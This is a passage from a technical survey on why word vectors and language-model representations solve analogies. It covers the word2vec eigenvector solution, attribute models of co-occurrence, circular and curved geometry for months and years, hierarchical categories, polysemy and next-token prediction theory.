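| Approximate model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Factorised M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
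| Factorised positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorised PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The scores in this table can be compared with each other but not with most earlier ones, because the small vocabulary covers only 53% of the analogy pairs and leaves far fewer wrong answers to choose from. Factorising M* comes within two percentage points of word2vec and takes about ten minutes, while training took over an hour on the same home computer. Training the approximate model gives slightly worse results than the direct calculation, although both are meant to produce the same vectors. This is probably because the training was imperfect, since the approximate model was more sensitive than word2vec to the learning rate.

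The full PMI table is the one with the exact parallelograms, but its best 200-dimensional approximation, measured by squared error, solves only 8.4% of analogies. The parallelograms therefore cannot explain why real vectors solve analogies without an account of how those vectors compress the table.

Positive PMI does about as well as word2vec on similarity but is over 17 points behind on analogies. M* keeps the negative associations that positive PMI discards, and Levy and Goldberg's 2014 results had already suggested that analogies depend on these associations. M* also limits the large positive values, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

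Different vectors can produce similar accuracy scores, so Karkada and colleagues also compared the directions along which the vectors vary most. Word2vec's directions matched the approximate model's closely and those from positive PMI less well. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy scores that the approximate model learns what word2vec learns.

### Which eigen-features are readable

To interpret a direction, Karkada and colleagues listed the words whose vectors point most nearly along it. These are some of the words for word2vec and for the closest direction in the approximate model:

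| Position in word2vec | Word2vec | Approximate model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank | tom, jones, david, frank |
| 2 | government, council, national, established | government, council, establishment, appointed |
| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface | bay, adjacent, located, north |
| 11 | combat, enemy, offensive, deployed | offensive, combat, war, artillery |
| 12 | whilst, trained, skills, competitions | trained, skills, whilst, studying |
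| 13 | britain, produced, anglo, ltd | britain, produced, considerable, price |

The first three are about biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. The eleventh is clearly about war. The twelfth seems to be about education and training, and the thirteenth mixes Britain with trade, so the labels are becoming less certain.

By the hundredth direction, neither model's list of words has an obvious topic. Word2vec's includes *il*, *northern*, *worker* and *oak*, and the approximate model's includes *doctor*, *bar*, *disc* and *oregon*. Such directions are still part of the solution, and the vectors have another hundred after this one. An eigenvector of M* therefore doesn't necessarily have a meaning people can name.

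The readable directions are also broad topics. None of those listed represents a relation that analogies test, such as gender, tense or the link between a country and its capital. If the vectors encode these relations, they must combine several eigen-features to do so.

### Offsets as a signal plus noise

To see how the eigen-features represent relations, Karkada and colleagues calculated vectors from M* for word pairs in the Google set and expressed each pair's offset in terms of them. A few of the leading eigen-features contributed most to the offsets, but the offsets did not line up with any single one.

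For pairs such as *going* and *went*, the strongest contributions came from directions whose top words included *government* and *appointed*, *produced* and *exports*, *subsequently* and *reign*, and *early* and *later*. Karkada and colleagues note that many of these relate to history or change over time, which fits the past tense. This is plausible because Wikipedia describes historical events mostly in the past tense, but such connections are easy to find after seeing the words.

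They then measured how much the offsets in a relation have in common. For a relation with N word pairs, the dot products between all the offsets form an N × N table G. G has only one non-zero eigenvalue if the offsets are identical, and many eigenvalues of broadly similar size if they are unrelated. The real tables had one large eigenvalue, well separated from the rest, which roughly followed the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. This distribution describes the eigenvalues of tables built from random noise.

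This suggests a simple model of the offsets:

offset = shared signal + random noise.

The shared signal is close to the average offset, which accounted for over 90% of the large eigenvalue in every relation in the Google set. The match with the noise distribution is less certain. A relation has about 30 pairs, while the distribution is exact only for infinitely large tables. Karkada and colleagues also adjusted one of the distribution's parameters by hand. For 1,024-entry vectors, the best fit treated the noise as having about 91 dimensions. They think this is because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

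Their signal-to-noise ratio is the largest eigenvalue of G divided by the average non-zero eigenvalue. For example, if 30 offsets have length one and the same cosine c between any two, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 29c and the average is 1, so the ratio is 1 + 29c. In the Google News vectors, Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.295 for inflections, which gives a ratio of about 9.6, and 0.031 for lexicographic relations, which gives 1.9.

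The ratio rises and then falls as the number of dimensions increases. The leading eigen-features contain most of the signal, so adding them raises the ratio, while later ones add mostly noise. Some of the initial rise is automatic because the ratio cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Relations with a higher peak ratio tended to have higher analogy accuracy, although Karkada and colleagues describe the ratio as only a coarse predictor.

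Accuracy doesn't have to fall when the ratio does. Suppose each offset consists of a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 1, and the random parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. The cosine between two offsets is 1/2. If extra dimensions increase the random parts to length 2, the cosine falls to 1/5, but the dot product between the offsets is still 1. This dot product is the term in Fournier and colleagues' formula for the 3CosAdd score that measures whether the offsets agree, so it raises the correct answer's score by as much as before.

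The extra noise also raises or lowers the scores of wrong answers, but this matters only when the changes are large enough to cancel the boost. Extra dimensions can also help separate words that a smaller model confuses. The usual rescaling of vectors to length one changes the numbers in this example, but Karkada and colleagues got almost the same accuracy when they rescaled only the candidate answers.

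In this account, low-dimensional vectors help because they leave out eigen-features that are mostly noise, whereas in the theory of Arora and colleagues they help because errors average out across a large vocabulary. Korchinski and colleagues likewise found that the leading eigenvectors already contain the analogies, which become stronger and then level off as more eigenvectors are added. The training solution does not explain why the text should produce such eigenvectors.

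### From the approximate model back to word2vec

The exact solution depends on the special weighting, which word2vec does not use. Word2vec similarly reduces the influence of common words by discarding frequent words and raising frequencies to the power 3/4, but neither step gives every pair equal weight. The special weights depend on how often each pair co-occurs, so a program would have to count the pairs before using the weights.

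By the same algebra, using k random words for each real neighbour instead of one changes the target from 2(M − 1)/(M + 1) to 2(M − k)/(M + k). If k is 5, a pair that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts has a target of −1.33 instead of 0. Typical dot products are then further from zero, where the approximation is less accurate. The main comparison with word2vec used k = 1, so the close match there may not extend to the larger values of k that people often use.

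The account of the training path is also less certain than the theorem about its endpoint. The simple growth equation assumes that the vectors already line up with the eigenvectors of M*, but real training starts from random vectors. Karkada and colleagues argue that the leading directions line up early, before the loss falls noticeably, and their experiments support this. Their derivation is not a complete proof, because it relies on approximations and on starting values that approach zero.

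The paper's condition for learning directions in separate steps is harder to meet when eigenvalues are nearly equal. The squared starting scale must be far below 0.1 for eigenvalues of 10 and 5, but far below 10⁻¹⁷ for 10 and 9. We should therefore expect clear steps for the first few directions, where the eigenvalues are well separated, and a more gradual process later. The final vectors given by the theorem don't depend on the order of learning.

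Because each word has a single vector, the model also cannot learn the parts of M* with negative eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues consider this harmless, because M* had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues in their test and the model could learn only 200. But a model with separate context vectors would keep the 200 eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value, and some of those could be negative.

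Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found about as many negative as positive eigenvalues in M*. They also solved the version with separate context vectors, for the case where these begin as a random rotation or reflection of the word vectors. Normally, the best fit doesn't determine the word vectors, because one can stretch them along any direction and shrink the context vectors to compensate. With this start, training keeps the two sets in balance. Each word vector then has the coordinates √|λ|·u(i), and its context vector has the same coordinates with the signs reversed wherever λ is negative. Allen and colleagues had found the same kind of reflection for squared error in 2019.

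The tests did not include GloVe or the largest models. For SGNS, the factorised M* vectors were close to word2vec, even though word2vec had separate context vectors and its own weighting. This suggests that these differences matter fairly little for analogies among common words.

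## What in the text produces parallelograms, and what produces circles, 2025 to 2026

According to the 2025 solution, word vectors keep the leading eigenvectors of the normalised co-occurrence matrix M*. Those eigenvectors come from the text, so explaining analogies also requires explaining why the text produces parallelograms. Korchinski and colleagues trace the parallelograms to attributes that words have, such as being royal or female. Months, years and categories such as *bird* and *animal* follow other co-occurrence patterns, and their vectors form circles, curves and trees respectively, where a fixed offset no longer solves analogies.

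### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues model each word as a list of d attributes, each either +1 or −1. With royalty and gender as the only attributes, *king* is (+1, −1), *queen* is (+1, +1), *man* is (−1, −1) and *woman* is (−1, +1). Every combination of values is a word, so d attributes give 2^d words.

Each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1 and affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, both values of every attribute are equally common. The co-occurrence ratio M for two words is then the product of one factor per attribute, which is 1 + s if the words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ.

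Suppose the strength is 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. *King* and *queen* match on royalty and differ on gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The whole table is:

| M | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| queen | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| man | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| woman | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

In the first column, *king* − *man* + *woman* gives 1.92 − 0.48 + 0.32 = 1.76, but the entry for *queen* is 1.28. If we replace each entry with its natural logarithm, the same sum is 0.652 + 0.734 − 1.139 = 0.247, which is exactly ln 1.28.

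To see where the error in M comes from, let a be +1 if two words match on royalty and −1 if they don't, and let g be the same for gender. Then

M = (1 + 0.6a)(1 + 0.2g) = 1 + 0.6a + 0.2g + 0.12ag,

ln M = −0.244 + 0.693a + 0.203g.

Each term in these sums corresponds to one eigenvector. M has a constant, a royalty term, a gender term and a product term, ag. The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, so ln M has no product term.

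Vectors that reproduce M have four coordinates. For *king* they are (1, 0.77, −0.45, −0.35), and the other three words have the same numbers with different signs. In the first three coordinates, the four words form a perfect parallelogram. The last coordinate, which comes from the product term, is 0.35 for *queen* and *man* and −0.35 for *king* and *woman*, so *king* − *man* + *woman* gives −1.04 there instead of *queen*'s 0.35.

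With d attributes, ln M is a constant plus one term for each attribute, and its rank is at most d + 1, even if one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. M itself can have rank 2^d. With eight attributes, the rank is at most 9 for ln M but can be 256 for M. Apart from a shift shared by every word, a word's vector in ln M is its list of attributes with each entry multiplied by a fixed amount, so the parallelograms are exact whatever the strengths are.

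### Dimensions, noise and missing pairs

The model predicts how accuracy changes with the number of dimensions. In the example, the eigenvalues of M are 4, 2.4, 0.8 and 0.48. The first two dimensions represent only the constant and royalty, so with those alone *king* and *queen* have the same vector. Adding the third dimension separates them, and after adding the fourth, the four word vectors no longer form a parallelogram.

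With more attributes, a product term can enter the vectors before some of the attributes do. For example, attributes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 have a product term with strength 0.72, which enters before an attribute with strength 0.3. In simulations with eight attributes of widely varying strength, vectors from ln M solved every analogy once they had eight dimensions. In most runs, vectors from M never reached full accuracy, and they got worse as more product terms were added.

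Korchinski and colleagues also found higher accuracy with the logarithm of M than with M itself on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Different relations became solvable at different dimensions, as expected if their attributes differ in strength. But for Wikipedia they used ln(M + 0.01), which keeps the value finite for word pairs that never co-occur. The model has no such pairs, so it doesn't explain why plain PMI did so badly in the 2025 comparison with word2vec.

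Real co-occurrence counts are noisy, so Korchinski and colleagues added a random number to each entry of ln M. If σ is the typical size of these numbers, the largest eigenvalue of the noise is about 2σ√(2^d), while the eigenvalue of an attribute is proportional to 2^d. With eight attributes (d = 8) and σ = 1, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 32. An attribute with strength 0.6 has an eigenvalue of about 177, well above the noise, but one with strength 0.05 has an eigenvalue of only 13 and would be lost in it. Attributes stand out more in a larger vocabulary because their eigenvalues grow faster than those of the noise.

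The model also works without most of its words, which matters because no language has a word for every combination of attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removes over 97% of the table, and added some noise. The vectors still solved analogies very well once they had 12 dimensions. In general, the model needs many more words than attributes.

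A similar argument explains why analogies survived when Chiang and colleagues deleted the sentences that contained both words of a pair. Removing all pairs that differ only in gender, such as *king* and *queen*, changes one entry in each row of the table, or 256 of 65,536 entries when there are eight attributes. The other entries still contain the gender pattern, so the leading eigenvectors hardly change. Removing the matching pairs from the Wikipedia table also had little effect on accuracy, except in vectors with many dimensions. In the calculation, though, Korchinski and colleagues set the removed entries of ln M to zero, as if the words co-occurred exactly as often as chance predicts. Deleting sentences is a more extreme change, because it leaves the pair with no co-occurrences.

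### How much the attribute model explains

The ratio condition holds in this model by construction. For any word w, the royalty factor cancels in p(w|king)/p(w|queen), leaving a ratio that depends only on the gender of w. The same happens in p(w|man)/p(w|woman), so the two ratios are equal. One could fairly object that Korchinski and colleagues have assumed what they set out to explain.

But their assumption of independent attributes explains more than the ratio condition, which concerns one analogy at a time and doesn't determine how many dimensions the vectors need. The assumption applies to the whole vocabulary and implies a table of low rank, which accounts for the effects of dimension, noise and missing pairs. The model doesn't explain why attributes in real text should act independently, and the Wikipedia experiments test only the consequences of this assumption. Some pairs, such as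 *queen* and *bee*, clearly violate it. Without noise, the model also makes all the offsets in a relation identical, whereas Fournier and colleagues measured average cosines below 0.3, so the departures from the model must be large.

Parallelograms can also arise for a reason unrelated to word counts. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) considers four people: a published and an unpublished writer, and a published and an unpublished nonwriter. Any vectors that encode both features, being a writer and being published, exactly and in as few dimensions as possible must form a parallelogram. However, trained vectors do not encode features exactly, and the paper attributes their analogies to co-occurrence statistics.

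### A text of 24 sentences

The attribute model assumes the co-occurrence ratios. Torii, Maeda and Hidaka (2024), in *Distributional hypothesis as isomorphism between word-word co-occurrence and analogical parallelograms*, started from sentences instead. They wrote a toy text of 24 three-word sentences, such as "king wear tie" and "king live palace". Its eight subjects differ in sex, royalty and number (singular or plural). Each subject appears in three sentences, one for each attribute, and the object of each sentence, one of six in the text, indicates the subject's value for that attribute.

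If all 24 sentences are equally common, the rows of co-occurrence counts for the eight subjects form a parallelepiped, a slanted box whose faces are all parallelograms. If the sentences have random probabilities instead, the rows no longer form a parallelepiped, even though the same words still occur together. Torii and colleagues proved that the rows form one exactly when, for each object, the four sentences containing it are equally common. For example, *king* has to appear with *tie* as often as *man* does.

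This condition is too strict for real text, in which *man* is far more common than *king*. The condition is strict because the theorem concerns raw counts, which depend on word frequency. The toy text also avoids the problem that logarithms solve, because each object depends on only one attribute. A word like *duke*, which depends on both sex and royalty, would make the factors multiply again.

Torii and colleagues saw the same weakness of raw counts in 2.9 billion words of Wikipedia. They limited the vocabulary to the 905 words of the Google test and the words that occur most often near them:

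| Vectors | 1,487 words | 10,072 words |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | under 6% | about 5% |
| Logarithms of counts | about 40% | about 35% |
| Logarithms, reduced to 300 dimensions | 61% | 50% |
| Word2vec without negative sampling | 56 to 60% | 59% |
| Word2vec with negative sampling, artificial text | 38% | 40% |
| Word2vec with negative sampling, all of Wikipedia | 75% | 69% |

Torii and colleagues conclude that negative sampling is not essential for analogies, which fits the earlier successes of hierarchical softmax. The scores of 38% and 40% are weak evidence that negative sampling does harm, because they trained those vectors on artificial text generated from the word-pair counts. Training on all of Wikipedia gave the highest scores in the table, but it also used a much larger vocabulary.

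### Why February − January + July is not August

Some relations that are perfectly regular have no common offset. The step from one month to the next is an example. Place the 12 months evenly around a circle of radius 1, with January at 0°, February at 30° and July at 180°. Then

February − January = (0.87, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.13, 0.5).

Adding the January-to-February offset to July, at (−1, 0), gives (−1.13, 0.5). That point is 0.27 from June, at (−0.87, 0.5), and 1.04 from August, at (−0.87, −0.5). The offset leads back to June because the step from July to August points in the opposite direction to the step from January to February.

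The 12 steps around the circle add up to zero, so their average offset is zero. The average cosine between two different steps is −1/11, or about −0.09. Judged by the offset measure of Fournier and colleagues, the vectors would appear not to encode this relation at all. But every step is the same 30° rotation, which we can apply to any month by multiplying its vector by a fixed matrix.

The analogy fails even without a perfect circle, as long as the dot product of two months' vectors depends only on the number of months between them and falls as that number grows. June and August are both one month from July and five months from January. But June is four months from February while August is six, so June gets a higher score in *February* − *January* + *July* than August, the correct answer.

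### Why months form a circle

In their 2026 paper on symmetry in language statistics, Karkada and colleagues found that months in Wikipedia roughly meet this condition. How often two months co-occur, compared with chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. Each row of the month table is then the same as the row above it, shifted by one place. Tables of this kind have waves as their eigenvectors. If C(t) is the entry for two months t apart, multiplying the table by a cosine wave with n cycles per year gives

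Σ_j C(j − i) cos(2πnj/12) = λ_n cos(2πni/12), with λ_n = Σ_t C(t) cos(2πnt/12).

The wave comes back unchanged apart from the factor λ_n, and the same is true of the sine wave. Their main proposition follows from this. If the vectors reproduce the table and its eigenvalues are positive, month i has the coordinates

√(λ_n/6) cos(2πni/12) and √(λ_n/6) sin(2πni/12)

for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, except that the fastest wave, n = 6, has only one coordinate and a different scale. The general version covers any evenly spaced words on a cycle, or on a grid that wraps round in several dimensions.

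The two coordinates for n = 1 trace the circle. On Wikipedia, C(t) falls roughly exponentially with the interval, which makes λ_n largest for the slowest wave. The circle therefore lies in the first two principal components, the directions of greatest variation. The next wave has two cycles per year and bends the circle up and down like the rim of a Pringles crisp. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also found this bending in the third component for months.

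Karkada and colleagues calculated word vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and the months formed a circle in calendar order. The months formed a similar circle in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 calendar dates as a single word, the curves also had the predicted shapes. The relative sizes of the waves matched the theory, but their absolute sizes usually didn't, probably because the real table also has negative eigenvalues.

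Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how the months co-occur with each other by setting all the month–month entries of M* to zero. They then calculated 1,000-entry vectors from the full table of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* occurs more often near *August*. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not.

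They explain this by treating the time of year as a hidden variable that makes each seasonal word more likely around its own date. As the number of seasonal words increases, the eigenvalues of the circle then grow, and the 144 entries for pairs of months make up less of the table. Attributes are protected in essentially the same way in the model of Korchinski and colleagues.

The two models can also be combined. If the time of year and the yes/no attributes affect co-occurrence independently, their contributions to ln M add. The vectors then form a circle in some dimensions and parallelograms in others, and the two sets of dimensions are at right angles. Whether an offset works therefore depends on the relation as well as on the training algorithm.

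A circle of words doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for days of the week in three language models. Near the start of Llama-3.1-8B's computation, they moved the internal vector for a weekday around the circle in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Mentioning an hour of the day shifted the vector by at most 6.3°, about as much as unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. They conclude that the days behave like seven separate states. This is consistent with the theory of Karkada and colleagues, which predicts only where the words themselves lie.

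### Years on a rippled curve

A range of years has a beginning and an end, so it doesn't close into a circle. Karkada and colleagues assume that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the number of years between two dates. The solution again consists of sine and cosine waves, but their wavelengths no longer divide the range evenly. The slowest wave completes more than half a cycle but less than a full one, so it moves in one direction through the middle years and turns back towards both ends of the range. Faster waves add progressively smaller ripples.

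The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 closely followed these curves, except for kinks at the two world wars, which occur because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars. In Gemma 2 2B, years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also have similar vectors because the model processes years digit by digit.

Years have no common offset either, if the vectors reproduce the whole table. Take the step from one year to the next and the same step n years later. The dot product of the two offsets is

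2C(n) − C(n − 1) − C(n + 1),

which is slightly negative when C falls exponentially. The offsets are nearly perpendicular. Low-dimensional vectors are different, because they keep mainly the slow waves, and along the slowest wave most steps go the same way.

A program can still read the year from the vectors with a weighted sum of their coordinates. The slowest wave gives a rough date, and each faster wave makes it more precise. Karkada and colleagues proved that the error falls steadily as the sum includes more waves, and confirmed this on vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. A relation can therefore be easy to read from the vectors even if adding an offset doesn't work.

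### From months to chords and stars

The argument about months relies on a symmetry in the co-occurrence ratios, which stay the same when every month moves forward by one. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the argument to any group of symmetries that can turn each word of a family into any other. They proved that the vectors must then consist of the group's irreducible representations, which for months are the waves. Each representation is, roughly, a smallest set of coordinates that the symmetries mix only among themselves, for example by rotating a plane.

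Storan and colleagues first repeated the test on months, using only 17 million words of Wikipedia. The interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The average cosine similarity between the months' positions and the prediction was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

Their second test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetries are moving every chord up or down by the same interval and turning chords upside down, which exchanges major and minor. If these symmetries are assumed to hold, the table has 19 independent numbers instead of 300, and those 19 still account for 82% of the variation. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. The chords' vectors matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths.

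The third case is the night sky. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the vectors should also contain finer patterns, called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues found these harmonics in the expected order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the objects' positions had an average cosine of 0.92 with the true sphere.

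The evidence that this sphere comes from text is weaker. Vectors from four astronomy books matched the true positions with a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled labels. But Storan and colleagues had chosen these four from 24 books because co-occurrence in them was related to the objects' positions. In the Wikipedia sample, the correlation between co-occurrence and position was only 0.01. Storan and colleagues argue that larger models were trained on much more text of the right kind, and a simulation suggests that 32 to 64 times as much would be enough.

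Parallelograms require attributes that act independently, as well as symmetry. In the simple attribute model, exchanging male and female in every word leaves the table unchanged, so this exchange is a symmetry. But the table would keep that symmetry even if ln M included the product term ag, which breaks the parallelogram. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words have no such symmetry.

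### Categories within categories

Attributes like royalty can combine freely, but categories often cannot. For example, a bird must be an animal and can't be a plant. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied such hierarchies using WordNet, a database that links each word to more general ones. They found that the average M* of two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them.

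In Nava and Wyart's main example, *organism* divides into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. If M* depends only on distance in the tree, swapping the two branches below any word leaves M* unchanged. They proved that each eigenvector then either depends only on a word's level in the tree or contrasts the two branches below one word. The leading contrasts go from broad to fine. The first eigenvector has the same sign for every word, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

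Nava and Wyart tested this on thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The leading eigenvectors matched the prediction much better than they did with shuffled labels, both in word vectors and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word. Kiho Park and colleagues had argued that in language models, the step from a general concept to a specific one must be perpendicular to the general concept, so that a model can change *bird* to *fish* without affecting *animal*. Nava and Wyart found that co-occurrence alone produces approximately this pattern.

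The organism tree also lacks a common offset. Its fitted curve is M* = 1.967·e^(−1.235 × distance). If vectors reproduce this curve exactly, the offset from *animal* to *bird* has a cosine of only 0.03 with the offset from *plant* to *flower*. Fournier and colleagues found a similar average, 0.031, for lexicographic relations, although those also include synonyms and opposites. The low scores for such relations may therefore reflect how the words co-occur, and better training would not necessarily raise them.

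### Words with several meanings

All these models give each word a single position, whether in a list of attributes, on a circle or in a tree. Korchinski and colleagues note that this is a problem for *bank*, which can be a business, the side of a river or a verb. Nava and Wyart excluded words with more than one meaning among their candidates. *May* is both a month and a common verb, and its vector lies away from the circle, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the circle's plane. Storan and colleagues separated the two meanings of *May* before counting.

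An older result describes what happens to the vector of such a word. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used a version of their drifting-topic model in which a word's vector is a linear function of the average vector of the text around it. If 10% of the uses of *may* are the month, then 10% of the surrounding text comes from that meaning, and

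v_may ≈ 0.1 v_month + 0.9 v_verb.

The offset from *April* to *May* would then mostly lead to the verb.

To test the formula, Arora and colleagues merged pairs of unrelated words in Wikipedia into artificial words with two meanings and trained new vectors. With 1,000 merged pairs, the GloVe vectors of the artificial words had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted mixture. With 30,000 pairs, the average fell to 0.77.

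The PMI table takes the logarithm after combining a word's meanings, so it doesn't mix them in this way. Suppose *bank* means a business half the time and a riverside the other half, and the co-occurrence ratios of these meanings with *river* are 0.5 and 20. The combined ratio is their average, 10.25, which gives a PMI of 2.33, while the average of the two PMI values is 1.15. The stronger association dominates each entry, and a single list of independent attributes generally can't reproduce such a row.

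Language models can avoid much of this problem. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, starts with one vector for *bank* but computes a new one for each occurrence from the surrounding text. Karkada and colleagues saw this effect in Gemma 2 2B. *May* stayed out of place in every layer when they entered the month names alone, but it moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer when they entered "The month of the year is May".

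## Whether the explanations reach language models, 2023 to 2026

The theories of SGNS cover a model that learns one fixed vector per word from pairs of a word and one neighbour. A language model predicts the next word from all the preceding text, passes its vectors through many layers, and computes a different vector for a word in each sentence. Some of the older results have close counterparts for language models, but which ones depends on the part of the model.

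### Input, output and internal vectors

A transformer starts with a table of input vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer adds something to the vector at every position in the text, and the running totals are the model's internal vectors, also called activations. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the current internal vector h with an output vector g for each token. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

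p(y|x) = exp(h_x·g_y)/Σ exp(h_x·g_z),

where x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and the sum runs over all tokens z. Parallelograms could appear among the input, output or internal vectors. Finding them in one set doesn't establish them in another, although some models, such as GPT-2, use a single table for input and output.

The counting argument from 2014 applies most directly to the output vectors. The sum in the formula is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels in a ratio:

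h_x·(g_king − g_man) = ln [p(king|x)/p(man|x)].

If this ratio equals p(queen|x)/p(woman|x) after every text x, and the vectors h_x span the whole space, the output vectors form an exact parallelogram. This is the ratio condition with whole texts in place of single context words. It is harder to satisfy because there are far more texts than words. For example, the text "The worker bees feed the" violates it.

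Long texts also rarely occur twice in the training data, so almost none of the possible next tokens has ever followed a given text. Training can always lower the loss further by reducing the scores of the tokens that never did. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, worked out where gradient descent leads if the context vectors are fixed. The difference in score between two tokens that did follow a text approaches the logarithm of their odds. If *king* followed the text twice as often as *queen*, its score ends up ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher. In SGNS, the corresponding difference would be a difference in PMI, which also corrects for how common the two words are overall.

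### Concepts that a text leaves open

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, treat each word as a list of yes/no concepts, much as Korchinski and colleagues later did for word vectors. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next word could be *king* or *queen*. With m concepts there are 2^m words and 3^m kinds of text, because a text can settle each concept as yes or no, or leave it open. The model fits a table with the probability of each word after each kind of text. For seven concepts, the table has 128 words and 2,187 kinds of text.

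Jiang and colleagues' first theorem is close to the older theories because it assumes a version of the ratio condition: the learned odds of male to female are the same after every text that leaves gender open, whatever the word's other concepts. They justify this by assuming that the concepts are independent. The offsets *king* − *queen* and *man* − *woman* then have the same dot product with the vectors of all those texts, so they match in the directions those vectors span. However, the theorem also requires the learned odds of *man* to *woman* to be right after "The ruler of a kingdom is a". The model of text gives both words a probability of zero there, so the training data don't determine the odds.

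The second argument is new, and it relies on those zero probabilities. A text that settles gender as female makes *king* impossible, and the model can approach a probability of zero only by continually widening the gap between the scores of *queen* and *king*. Let w₁ be the vector of a text that settles only that the word is female, w₀ the vector of one that settles only that it is male, and Δ the offset *queen* − *king*. Jiang and colleagues study the simplified loss

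exp(−w₁·Δ) + exp(w₀·Δ).

The offset *woman* − *man* has the same loss, with the same w₁ and w₀, so gradient descent pushes both offsets in the same direction. For example, let w₁ be (1, 0) and w₀ be (−1, 0), and let the two offsets start at (0.1, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.4), where their cosine is −0.79. Training changes only the first entry of each, and once both first entries have reached 10, the cosine is 0.996. Jiang and colleagues proved that the cosine approaches 1 as training continues indefinitely. If training also updates the text vectors, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the offsets also align with the difference between the text vectors.

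In the SGNS theory, parallel offsets come from matching ratios, and pairs that never co-occur are a complication. Here, the impossible words produce the parallel offsets, even if the odds don't match. But the proof covers only two kinds of text per concept and assumes that the rest of next-word prediction doesn't interfere.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and all kinds of text, the interference was small, and the average cosine between output offsets for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00. The alignment was weaker in Meta's language model LLaMA-2, where Jiang and colleagues tested 27 concepts built on the BATS word pairs. Output offsets for the same concept were still clearly more aligned than those for different concepts, which were nearly perpendicular. They also compared LLaMA-2's internal vectors for the same sentences in French and Spanish. The average difference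 between the two languages lined up better with output offsets for related concepts than for unrelated ones, as the theory predicts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Because these tests used an already trained model, they can't show that the proposed training mechanism caused the alignment.

### Which words can follow which texts

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from a table with a row for each token and a column for each text, without assuming any hidden concepts. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the text in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. If 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000 follow a text, the entries in its column become 0.98 for those tokens and −0.02 for the rest. Unlike PMI, these values don't depend on how often a token follows a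 text.

The counts drop out because the gap between possible and impossible tokens grows without limit, while the differences among the possible ones stay finite, so this gap determines the directions of the vectors late in training. Under the assumptions below, the output vectors are built from the table's singular vectors, each scaled by the square root of its singular value. Karkada and colleagues' solution for the approximate SGNS loss has the same form but comes from a different table.

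The result assumes that each text's vector can take any value, whatever the architecture, that training continues indefinitely, and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect a model with fewer dimensions to keep the directions with the largest singular values, but their evidence is a preliminary test on artificial data with squared error. They prove that the centred table is the right one for symmetric cases and rely on experiments for the others.

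The theory gives less reason to expect parallelograms than the PMI theory does. An exact parallelogram requires the entry for *king* minus the entry for *man* to equal the entry for *queen* minus the entry for *woman* after every text:

| Text | king | man | queen | woman | Parallelogram? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes: 1 − 0 = 1 − 0 |
| My father is a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes: 1 − 1 = 0 − 0 |
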